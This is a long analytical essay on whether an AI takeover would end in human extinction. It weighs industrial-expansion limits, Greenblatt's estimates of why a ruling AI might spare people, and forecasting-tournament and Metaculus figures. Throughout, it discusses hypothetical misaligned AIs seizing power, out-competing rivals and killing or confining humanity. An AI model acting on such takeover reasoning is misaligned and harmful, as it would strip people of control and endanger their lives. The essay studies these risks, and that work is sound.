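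Whether survivors lost their habitat would depend heavily on the scale of those activities. An AI that stopped after five doublings would use 640 terawatts. This would produce waste heat equal to about 0.5% of the sunlight Earth absorbs or, if the power were solar, require panels on roughly a tenth of the land. That could be terrible for the people living there, but large areas would remain habitable. The argument therefore applies only to an AI that wants a great deal of growth.

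Competition is one reason to expect an AI to build a great deal. Binder compares two countries whose economies could each grow at 80% a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will have about twice the output of the second within two years. Rival AIs would face the same pressure to grow, since one that held back could lose its power to a faster-growing rival. An AI without rivals would not face this pressure.

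### Why growth might start on Earth

Some critics expect a superintelligence to leave the Earth alone because space has far more energy and material. The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Asteroids contain metal, and no survivors would be in the way there.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky replies that the billionaire Bernard Arnault would not give someone $77 just because he has $170 billion, although $77 is the same share of his wealth as the sunlight reaching Earth is of the Sun's output. The comparison explains why an AI might not spare even a tiny share of the available resources, but it does not show that the AI would gain much by taking that share.

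The better reason to expect the AI to use the Earth is that it would start here. Its first factories would be on Earth, and it would need materials and energy to launch anything into space. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that wants to reach as much of the universe as possible would reach less of it by waiting, because distant galaxies are moving out of reach. Using the Earth first would save time, even if the Earth were worth little in the long run.

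Living things might be part of that first stock of energy. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalls, without having checked the figure recently, that burning everything alive on a square metre yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on it. The AI would gain this energy only once. That could matter to an AI in a great hurry, but it's a weak motive compared with using the land permanently.

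An AI that moved into space early could still harm the survivors. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to build a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors around the Sun. If the swarm blocked a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, the same formula gives 7 to 8°C of cooling before feedbacks. A complete swarm would end farming. The AI could leave a moving gap for the Earth if it had a reason to, but it would have to design the swarm around that gap and keep the collectors' own heat from overheating the planet.

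### What could slow the expansion

Most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth. Binder thinks this forecast implies that full automation will not happen, because once machines did all the work, the existing stock of equipment could reproduce itself far faster than that. His own estimate is therefore conditional on full automation. Cotra and Lee disagree about this condition, specifically about when robots could replace workers. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026) is an interview with Binder about the series. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is.

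Others point to particular bottlenecks. A reader of Binder's first part had thought chip production would be the hardest thing to double every year, but on reflection did not expect it to prevent fairly fast growth. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that solar-powered factories could not double as fast as Forethought suggests, because panels must first produce the energy to build the next set. Binder's estimate of ten days to a month includes that energy, so it supports doubling in weeks but not in a few days.

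Some materials would also run short. According to Binder, the solar design he studied would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, and of tin at around 1,000 terawatts. Seawater contains more iodine, and he expects engineers could design panels without caesium. These shortages would come well before panels covered all the land, so the expansion would depend on finding substitutes for several materials in quick succession.

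Heat might limit an AI's expansion on Earth. Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the main bottleneck of the coming decades will be the laws of thermodynamics and the Earth's finite capacity to absorb heat. An AI might then move its computers into space or stop expanding on the ground. But machines can work at temperatures that kill people. Warming of 12°C would be catastrophic for farmers but only a moderate cooling problem for a data centre, so the AI's need to stay cool might limit its expansion too late to protect them.

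A bottleneck that only slowed growth would postpone the danger. If doubling took ten years instead of one, industry's power use would still reach 10% of the sunlight Earth absorbs in about 92 years. The delay would give survivors more time to sabotage the expansion, and would make it more likely that the AI failed or changed its aims first. If none of that happened, the planet would stay habitable only if a physical limit stopped growth within about eight doublings for an AI that relied on solar panels, or nine or ten for one that relied on nuclear fuel.

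## Reasons a ruling AI might leave people alive

The main objection to the argument about survivors is that an AI could decide to protect the people in its way, even if no physical limit stopped its expansion in time. On this view, an AI in control of the world could cause extinction, and a completely indifferent one probably would, by destroying people's habitat. But an AI can be misaligned enough to seize power and still care slightly whether people live.

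In notes on fatalities from AI takeover, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt says he expects a takeover to be a disaster but finds it implausible that everyone would almost certainly die. His main reason is that sparing people would use very little of the AI's resources.

### The cost of sparing people

The AI could keep people alive and still expand. In the discussion below the notes, Greenblatt suggests that it could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters. It would then move people into them, pausing construction if the environment was about to become deadly, and resume building afterward. He thinks this would delay the expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

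An AI that wants to use distant galaxies would lose whatever moves out of reach while it delays. The galaxies move out of reach over billions of years. If this takes ten billion years, or 120 billion months, a month's delay would lose the AI roughly one part in 120 billion of everything it could ever use. This rough calculation is consistent with Greenblatt's estimate that the loss is well under a billionth.

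In a reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano also guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He pointed out that such fractions are small by human standards. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and a billionth is about $100,000.

Energy would not be an obstacle either. Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. Even if only 1% of the energy used to produce food reached the people who ate it, feeding them would take 80 terawatts, less than a thousandth of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

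These low estimates cover keeping people alive, but not keeping the Earth habitable. Greenblatt thinks that doing so would delay the AI by up to three years, though probably less than one, which might still lose it no more than about a billionth of the resources it could otherwise gain. Scanning people's brains and keeping them as digital copies, or uploads, might take only a trillionth. An AI with a very weak motive to spare people might therefore keep them in shelters or on computers while its industry boiled the oceans.

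### Where a motive might come from

Training might leave an AI with a slight concern for people. Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for treating people well. Greenblatt thinks this is reasonably likely to produce a small preference for respecting the wishes of existing beings, even if developers make only the effort their business requires.

Christiano argues that minds tend to form messy preferences, as people do. Human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on preserving the environment, on strangers, or even on respecting gods that most of them don't believe in. Concerns this small have so little effect that training would be unlikely to remove them.

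An AI with no concern for people might still spare them so that it could trade them later. If it met an alien civilisation that valued human survival, it might be able to exchange living humans for something it wanted. One such civilisation could be enough, even if most had no interest in humans.

Greenblatt also considers what decision theorists call acausal trade, which is trade between parties that never make contact. Suppose a distant civilisation wants people like us to survive but can never send a message to Earth. It can still work out roughly what AIs like the one on Earth want, and provide some of that in its own region only if it predicts that those AIs will spare people. The AI on Earth can work out that such a civilisation probably exists and is trying to predict its choice. If the AI spares people, it can expect more of what it wants to exist elsewhere in the universe.

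In another version of the idea, a civilisation simulates AIs that believe they have taken over a world, and rewards the ones that behave kindly. An AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind.

This reasoning works only if the AI cares about what happens in places it cannot reach and accepts an unusual theory of rational choice. Soares says it has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely. Greenblatt's estimate, however, depends heavily on it. When a reader asked how much of his optimism came from trade, he guessed 60%, with the other 40% coming from the AI's own concern.

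People probably could not secure their survival by trading with a ruling AI. Some critics of Yudkowsky appeal to comparative advantage, the economic rule that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. He replies that the rule does not guarantee that workers will produce enough to cover the cost of keeping them alive. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but for many owners that work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. An AI could likewise gain more by using the land and sunlight people need than by trading for anything people could make with those resources.

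### When a small motive is not enough

A small motive to keep people alive protects them only if it outweighs what the AI would lose by sparing them. Greenblatt describes three situations in which it might not, and puts their combined probability at around 20%.

The AI might be impatient. If it valued resources 5% less for each year of delay, waiting a month would lose it about 0.4% of everything it wanted, more than four million times a billionth. Much milder impatience would also be a problem. Greenblatt's example of a dangerous level is a loss of more than one part in a million from a month's delay, which corresponds to a discount of only about 0.0012% a year.

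He adds that impatient AIs would have less reason to attempt a takeover, because much of the reward would come late, and more reason to accept a deal from humans. This is a good reply for a very impatient AI, but not for one that discounts future rewards by 0.0012% a year, because decades spent preparing a takeover would barely reduce how much it values the reward.

Several AIs might also be competing. A month's delay would hardly matter to a single ruling AI, but it could make a competing AI lose to its rivals. If each AI's industry doubled every month, an AI that stopped for a month to build shelters for people would end up with half as much industry as its rival. The AIs could all agree to pause, but they might not trust one another. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

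Finally, the AI might never get around to it. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to their other work. A government that valued something at $100 a year would probably do nothing about it, because even deciding what to do would cost more. Greenblatt thinks an AI running an enormous industrial expansion might be better at this, so he considers such neglect plausible but unlikely.

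A small motive to spare people would also do little to prevent deaths during the takeover. If killing most people raised the AI's chance of keeping power by one percentage point, it would value that gain at 1% of everything, ten million times as much as a motive worth a billionth. The incentive would be strongest for an AI only slightly more powerful than humanity, which would have more to fear from human resistance. But mass killing could provoke a stronger response, or lose the AI human allies it still needed. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody.

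An AI might also want to harm people. It could develop strange preferences about them because they feature so heavily in its training, or it might threaten them to get something from a party that cares about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely because he expects an AI that reflected on its aims to settle on ones less specific than the fate of the humans now alive.

### Greenblatt's estimate

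Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive. Multiplying this by the 80% chance that such a motive is enough gives:

**0.85 × 0.80 = 68%**

He then allows for a 30% chance that the motive is large, meaning the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources for people. A motive of that size would probably overcome impatience or competition, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%, which raises the result to 72%. Since some AIs might not want to expand quickly, he ends up with about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. He puts the chance that it kills everyone at 15%, but does not show how he gets from 25% to 15%.

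All the figures in this table assume that a takeover has happened.

| Cause of death | Chance that it causes extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead, or wants to do something to them that amounts to killing them | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% of the cases in which expansion does not cause extinction |

Adding them gives:

**15% + 4% + (5% × 85%) ≈ 23%**

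Greenblatt rounds this to about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds 26 percentage points. The expected share of people killed is therefore about 50%. The outcomes behind this average range from a takeover in which hardly anyone dies to one that kills everyone.

These figures are Greenblatt's guesses, and he describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. One reader complained of never knowing how seriously to take such percentages and suspected that nobody knows enough to give a number.

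The definitions also matter. Greenblatt counts only deaths within 300 years of a takeover toward extinction. Someone who agrees to become a digital copy counts as alive, and someone the AI rewires into a very different person without consent counts as dead.

He later became somewhat less optimistic. In the discussion of the notes, he put the chance that rapid expansion kills more than half of humanity at 35%, and the chance that it causes something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. If his other estimates stayed the same, the total chance of extinction would rise to about a third. He also estimated a 35% chance that an AI would care enough by itself to leave people alive, and a 75% chance that trade would give it sufficient reason to. If these were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be 84%, almost the same as before. But he agrees that they are linked, because if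 few minds in the universe are kind, there would be few kind AIs and few buyers. The 75% also assumes that the AI cares about this kind of trade and that nobody offers it more for a different outcome.

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects to the middle of Greenblatt's range. He expects a takeover to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone, and puts expected deaths given a takeover at about 89%. He argues that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. This argument is persuasive for an AI that lets billions die through neglect, but less so for one that moves people into shelters before conditions become deadly, or one so powerful that resistance would not trouble it.

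### How likely even slight concern is

The estimate is very sensitive to its first number. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes agreed with the structure of the argument but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%. The commenter gave about 1% to concern from training, 1% to trade with versions of humanity that had built AI safely, and 5 to 10% to aliens. Replacing the 85% in Greenblatt's first step with 12.5%, the midpoint of the commenter's range, lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from 68% to 10%.

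The commenter's reason for the first 1% is that an AI would keep caring about people after becoming superintelligent only if its developers had solved much of alignment, the problem of giving AI the aims its developers intend. If they had solved that much, the AI would probably not have taken over. Soares similarly thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem".

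A takeover would show that the AI did not care enough about people to leave them in charge. It would be weaker evidence that the AI would refuse to give up even a billionth of its resources for them. Many people would never let animals run a country but would still pay something to stop them from suffering.

But an AI with a slight preference for human survival might not give up even a billionth of the resources within its reach to keep people alive. The commenter imagines an AI that counts each death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. For this AI, killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars. Our galaxy has roughly 100 billion stars, so the AI would let everyone die rather than lose a ten-thousandth of a galaxy that size. A billionth of everything within reach would probably be at least a whole galaxy.

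Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of concern, one that would lead the AI to give up a small share of its resources however rich it became. He thinks people often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. One critic answers that this trait might be common in humans but would be unnatural in a very advanced mind. Another says that an AI might have so many small concerns that it would not have enough resources to satisfy them all. Greenblatt does not think it is obvious that advanced AIs would judge everything by how much of the universe they could rearrange to their liking.

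Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI that cared about people would have to care in exactly the right way. Giving an AI some human-like values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight. An AI with something like curiosity and something like an urge to conserve nature might preserve an edited version of humanity that it liked better, just as many conservationists would remove malarial mosquitoes from nature if they could.

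Even an AI that aimed to let free people get what they want could go wrong. It might grant every wish, and so destroy humanity as soon as one person wished for it. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might decide that every animal counts equally and build a paradise for nematodes, because these tiny worms are the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, and they doubt that an AI would care about people even this much.

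Christiano answers that kindness includes paying attention to what others want. If people tried to help another species and found that it dreaded their help as much as death, most of them would try something else. An AI with a little of the same attitude would not need a perfect theory of human values to avoid killing everyone, since few of people's wishes are easier to discover than their wish not to die. Soares doubts that this would be enough, because people's wishes are inconsistent. People might approve of each small change and end up in a situation they would have rejected at the start.

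That reply is a better argument for a bad human future than for extinction. Most of the AIs in Yudkowsky and Soares's examples would keep humans in some form. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it to replace them with an "optimized" imitation, which he counts as killing them. Part of his disagreement with Greenblatt is therefore about which outcomes count as survival.

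Both sides also draw on humans, the single example of an intelligent species. Humans often show some kindness to weaker creatures, so such minds are possible, but this is weak evidence about AIs, which develop very differently. Human kindness also varies a great deal. In *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?*, a discussion that began in 2024, one participant pointed out that an AI might inherit some kindness from humans and still resemble anyone from Buddha to Stalin. People who are kind to their own dogs may ignore the suffering of animals they never see.

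Sparing people would take few of a ruling AI's resources, which is a good reason to doubt that a takeover would inevitably cause extinction. The small demand on resources cannot justify a figure as high as 85%, because it matters only if the AI wants to spare people. Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence could keep everyone alive if it wanted to, but does not think developers know how to make it want that.

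### Survival without power

People kept alive in an AI's shelters would have no land of their own, and the AI would control their food, their air and perhaps how many children they had. Their numbers might grow, but only for as long as the AI allowed it. Survivors of a nuclear winter, by contrast, could reclaim farmland, found new settlements and eventually rebuild industry.

The AI would remain a threat to people even while it was keeping them alive. Living in many separate shelters would give them little extra protection, because a single ruler would decide the fate of all of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance each century that the AI changes its aims, loses interest in people or falls to a rival that does not care about them. The chance of this happening is only about 3% within Greenblatt's limit of 300 years, but 63% over 10,000 years.

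Humanity could therefore suffer an existential catastrophe without dying out. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes two ways this could happen. If people lost control, AI systems would rule them politically but might leave them a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. If people lost autonomy, they could no longer make meaningful choices or shape their own future. The paper counts a loss of autonomy as humanity failing to survive, along with extinction and a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, but it does not count a loss of control alone.

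Yudkowsky and Soares compare even comfortable confinement to life in a terrarium, and think that losing all but a billionth of the universe would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale. Greenblatt agrees that the future would probably be much worse under misaligned AIs even if nobody died. He therefore doubts that many people should act differently if the chance of extinction after a takeover is 90% rather than 10%.

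The difference matters more to people who care mainly about those alive today. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. It would be deceptive to tell them that a takeover would almost certainly kill them if the speaker thinks survival in captivity is quite possible.

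## What forecasters say about catastrophe turning into extinction

Greenblatt's figure of about 25% for extinction after a takeover is one person's guess. Many other people have forecast both global catastrophe and extinction, and comparing the two forecasts gives a rough idea of how often they expect catastrophe to lead to extinction. The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

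### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term predictions, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or other relevant subjects. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, they read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout, and the organisers gave prizes for well-argued reasons.

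Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so for distant years the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts. This method is known as reciprocal scoring.

The forecasting questions defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humanity, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Williams explains that the organisers asked about pathogens only in separate surveys, without written reasons, because they worried that discussing how a disease could kill everyone might spread dangerous ideas.

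### The conditional probability

Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median forecast for catastrophe gives a rough probability of extinction given a catastrophe. The table shows the results for forecasts to 2100. The forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute and from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute.

| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
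|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
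| All causes | Superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |
| All causes | Experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as one caused by AI, but that extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. The order changes because they thought an AI catastrophe was nearly ten times as likely as a nuclear one to lead to extinction. The experts' estimates show no such reversal. AI experts gave higher probabilities for both catastrophe and extinction from AI than nuclear experts gave for nuclear weapons, but these were different people, and each group was judging the danger it knew best.

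The biology experts put the chance of extinction from pathogens at 1.01%, more than 80 times the superforecasters' combined figure of about 0.012%. Only seven experts answered, and Williams warns that they were not a representative sample, because the organisers had partly sought out people who study existential risk.

The last column contains ratios of medians, which can differ greatly from the ratio a typical forecaster had in mind. Take three invented forecasters:

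| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| B | 2% | 0.02% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 0.3% | 3% |

The median for catastrophe is 2% and the median for extinction is 0.3%, so the ratio of medians is 15%, but the median of the three people's own ratios is 3%. With other numbers, the ratio of medians could instead be the lower of the two. The real medians also don't add up. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from each cause sum to less than 0.5%, but their median for extinction from all causes, asked separately, was 1%.

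This kind of error could easily turn 18% into 10% or 30%. It is less likely to explain the whole difference between 18% and 2%, particularly since the same superforecasters answered both questions.

### Why the deadline matters

The ratios depend on the year by which the deaths have to happen. For AI, the superforecasters' ratio is 1% for 2030, 4% for 2050 and 18% for 2100. The AI experts' ratio is 6%, 22% and 25% for the same years.

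A simple explanation for the higher ratio at later dates is that survivors take time to die out. If a takeover in 2090 left scattered groups that lasted another 40 years, it would count as a catastrophe by 2100 but not as extinction. Another explanation is that forecasters expected later AI systems to be more capable, and so more likely to kill everyone. But greater capability is unlikely to explain why the superforecasters' ratio for nuclear weapons also rises, from 0.2% for 2030 to 2% for 2100.

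The tournament's questions therefore suit a fast extermination better than the slow decline central to the argument about survivors. After the tournament, however, the organisers surveyed forecasters about a later date, asking them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while AI experts gave 6% and 7%. Some of the increase between the two dates could come from disasters that begin after 2100, so it does not measure how long survivors would last.

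The forecasts also cover every sort of AI catastrophe, including wars and epidemics in which people use AI as a tool. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the catastrophes the AI experts had in mind were of this sort, and that 2% of those would end in extinction. Their overall figure of 25% would then imply that 48% of the other half, in which people lost control of the AI, would end in extinction.

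### The reasons participants wrote down

Many participants doubted that an AI could or would reach everyone. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand people elsewhere belong to uncontacted tribes that need nothing from the rest of the world. Another thought an AI would have no more reason to exterminate remote villagers than to exterminate all the world's raccoons. Some expected the armed forces of several nuclear powers to attack an AI while it was still trying to get control of mines, chip factories and robots.

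These are good arguments against a hunt for survivors, but they don't address habitat loss, which other participants raised. One team imagined an AI that lowered oxygen levels in the air to stop metal from corroding, regardless of the effect on living things. Another mentioned an AI that cooled the planet to suit its computers. A third suggested that several AIs might wipe out humanity as a by-product of fighting each other. The participants who expected remote people to survive and those who feared for them were often thinking of different causes of death.

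On nuclear weapons, participants disagreed mainly about nuclear winter. Some expected a catastrophic winter even after a war between India and Pakistan, while others doubted that a global war would cause one. The nuclear experts' median for catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but their median for extinction was more than seven times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about what a nuclear winter would do than about how likely a war was.

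When asked to divide an extra $10,000 between the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The organisers also asked them to allocate $50 billion as if nobody was spending anything yet. After the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear weapons and the second most to AI. Hadshar suggests they saw AI as underfunded at the margin.

### How far to trust these numbers

Months of discussion changed few minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this hard to explain if participants were weighing the evidence impartially, but easier if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

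About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were especially open to unorthodox ideas. People who gave high figures for one risk also tended to give high figures for the others, so their forecasts may partly reflect a general readiness to expect disaster.

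Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. When the organisers surveyed the public, asking for odds (such as "1 in 1,000") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. A member of the institute's staff thought the tournament's participants would be less affected. Even a much weaker effect would probably distort a forecast of 0.074% more than one of 4%, and so distort the ratio between them.

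Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower figures. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the medians for AI were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a ratio of 5%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the ratio was 8%. These groups were small, with 16 superforecasters and five experts, and it is unclear whether the skill carries over to forecasting real events. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known.

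The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 short-term questions that resolved by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall. That weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower figures on the basis of their track record. But a good forecast for 2025 is weak evidence about who is right on extinction in 2100. The institute plans to check more of the forecasts in 2030, when it will be able to see whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risks (*What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

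The tournament's figures are also old. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That probably matters more for how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was than for what they thought would happen to its survivors.

### Metaculus and catastrophes that kill 95%

The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, includes questions on whether a catastrophe of a given kind, if one happened, would reduce the human population by 95% or more. Users have forecast this conditional probability directly, so it doesn't have to be calculated by dividing one median by another.

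For AI, the median forecast has fallen sharply. It was 65% in September 2024 and 68% in October, when 226 people had answered. It was 57% when 230 had answered, probably late that year, and 45% when 241 had. The latest available value, from autumn 2025, was 30%, with 309 forecasters.

The median may have moved so much partly because opinion was split. When it was 45%, Metaculus displayed a range around it of 13% to 86%. If one camp expects nearly everyone to die and another expects most people to live, a few dozen new forecasters can move the median a long way without anyone changing their mind. The fall is therefore weak evidence that people who had studied the question became more hopeful.

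The answers for other catastrophes are lower and steadier. For a biological catastrophe, the median was 8% in September 2024 and 7% when 166 people had answered. For a nuclear catastrophe, it was 5% as of late 2025, although the mean was 11.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. The figure for a natural pandemic was 1%, from only 18 forecasters. AI's figure is well above the others, as it was in the tournament, even though different people answered a different question.

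Killing 95% of humanity would leave about 400 million people, roughly as many as lived in the fourteenth century. That would be far more than enough to recover from a nuclear war or a pandemic. The Metaculus figures therefore estimate how deadly a catastrophe would be, but provide little evidence about whether its survivors would then die out.

A separate question on the site covers extinction more closely. In October 2025, 76 forecasters gave a median 2% chance that AI would reduce humanity to below 5,000 people before 2100. It is tempting to combine this with the other answers. In October 2024, users gave a 30% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, a 37% chance that AI would be the cause if one happened, and a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95%:

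**0.30 × 0.37 × 0.68 ≈ 7.5%**

On these numbers, about a quarter of AI catastrophes that killed 95% of people would leave fewer than 5,000 alive (2% ÷ 7.5%). But by October 2025, the second figure had fallen to 27% and the third was around 30%. If the first stayed the same, the product is only 2.4%, and that share rises to more than four-fifths (2% ÷ 2.4%). Different people answered each question at different times, so neither result means much.

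### Extrapolating from small disasters

Some people try to avoid opinion altogether by extrapolating from disasters that have already happened. They usually rely on a power law, a curve on which each given multiplication of the death toll makes a disaster rarer by the same factor:

**chance that a disaster kills at least x people = (m ÷ x)^α**

Here m is the smallest death toll in the data, and α (alpha) sets how quickly large disasters become rare. If α is 1, disasters that kill at least 1,000 people are a tenth as common as those that kill at least 100. If α is 0.5, they are about a third as common.

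The economist Robin Hanson used power laws in a 2008 essay on catastrophe, social collapse and extinction. He pointed out that when a power law's exponent, α, is below 1, the few largest disasters account for most of the expected deaths, so a long run of small ones gives little reassurance. He also worried that a disaster could bring down economies and governments, causing far more harm than its direct damage.

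One side in the dispute about AI fits such a curve to the small AI disasters seen so far and gets a 0.004% chance of extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' figure is about 100 times as high, and the AI experts' is more than 700 times as high.

An invented example shows how sensitive this method is. Suppose AI causes one disaster a year that kills at least 10 people, and death tolls follow a power law up to eight billion.

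| α | Chance of everyone dying, per year | Over 75 years | Share of disasters killing 10% that kill everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 28,000 | 0.27% | 32% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 1.7 million | 0.004% | 20% |
| 1 | 1 in 800 million | 0.00001% | 10% |

Changing α from 0.5 to 1 makes the estimated probability of extinction 28,000 times lower. Data on small disasters can't determine α precisely enough to extrapolate from ten deaths to eight billion.

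The last column is more surprising, because the row that gives 0.004% for extinction also gives a 20% probability of extinction given a global catastrophe, close to the superforecasters' 18% for AI. The extrapolation gives a low risk of extinction because it assigns a very low probability to a global catastrophe, so it is no particular reason to think that survivors of one would be safe.

A power law in deaths does not account for how hard the last survivors are to kill. With α at 0.7, 96% of disasters that killed at least 95% of humanity would kill everyone. The power law gives absurd results for nuclear war. Deaths in wars follow a curve with α of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, which would imply that around a third of wars that killed at least 10% of humanity would leave nobody alive. Superforecasters put the figure for nuclear weapons at about 2%.

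A better method is to estimate the last step, from catastrophe to extinction, separately. Besiroglu, who wrote the Metaculus questions, does this for biological attacks in the background to one of them. He extrapolates a 0.0000014 chance per year of an attack that kills more than five billion people, then assumes that 10% of such attacks would lead to extinction. Over 75 years, that comes to about 0.001%. The 10% is a judgement about survivors, and nobody could derive it from records of past attacks.

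The other side says that no power law applies to AI, because a superintelligence would kill either everyone or no one. In a comment on a small Manifold prediction market, *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky writes that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everybody. A 2008 survey fits this view. Participants at a conference in Oxford gave superintelligent AI a 5% chance of killing a billion people by 2100 and the same chance of causing extinction. Taken at face value, these answers imply a 100% chance of extinction if superintelligent AI kills a billion people.

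This side is right that today's accidents come from systems that could not take over the world, so we can learn little from their death tolls about a system that could. Nobody could have used records of conventional bombing before 1945 to predict how many people an atomic bomb could kill. If there were a 10% chance of a takeover by 2100, and a quarter of takeovers killed everyone, the risk of extinction would be 2.5%, no matter how few people died in smaller accidents.

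The claim that an AI takeover would kill "everyone or no one" is too strong, because people might stop it halfway, or a ruling AI might protect some people. If there were no power law, one argument for a low risk would fail, but that would not show that the risk was high.

### Surveys that count survival as doom

Later studies have mostly covered broader outcomes than extinction. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together forecasters who were sceptical about AI risk and others who were concerned about it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups were roughly 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe. The institute looked for questions that would soon have answers and might narrow the gap, but it expected one of the best to narrow it by only about one point.

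The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were closer. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction, and the concerned group gave 40%.

These figures don't show how many survivors either group expected. Josh Rosenberg, one of the researchers, explained in a comment that the main outcome combined extinction with "unrecoverable collapse", which they defined partly as world output below $1 trillion a year. A small farming population that lasted for a very long time would meet that definition, even though humanity would have survived.

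Other well-known estimates also combine extinction with other outcomes. Hadshar lists a 5% estimate for existential catastrophe by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and a 5.8% estimate from the Future Fund, a former grant-maker, for AI either causing extinction or drastically curtailing humanity's potential. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer was 5% for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The popular term p(doom), for a person's probability of a terrible outcome from AI, often has no fixed definition.

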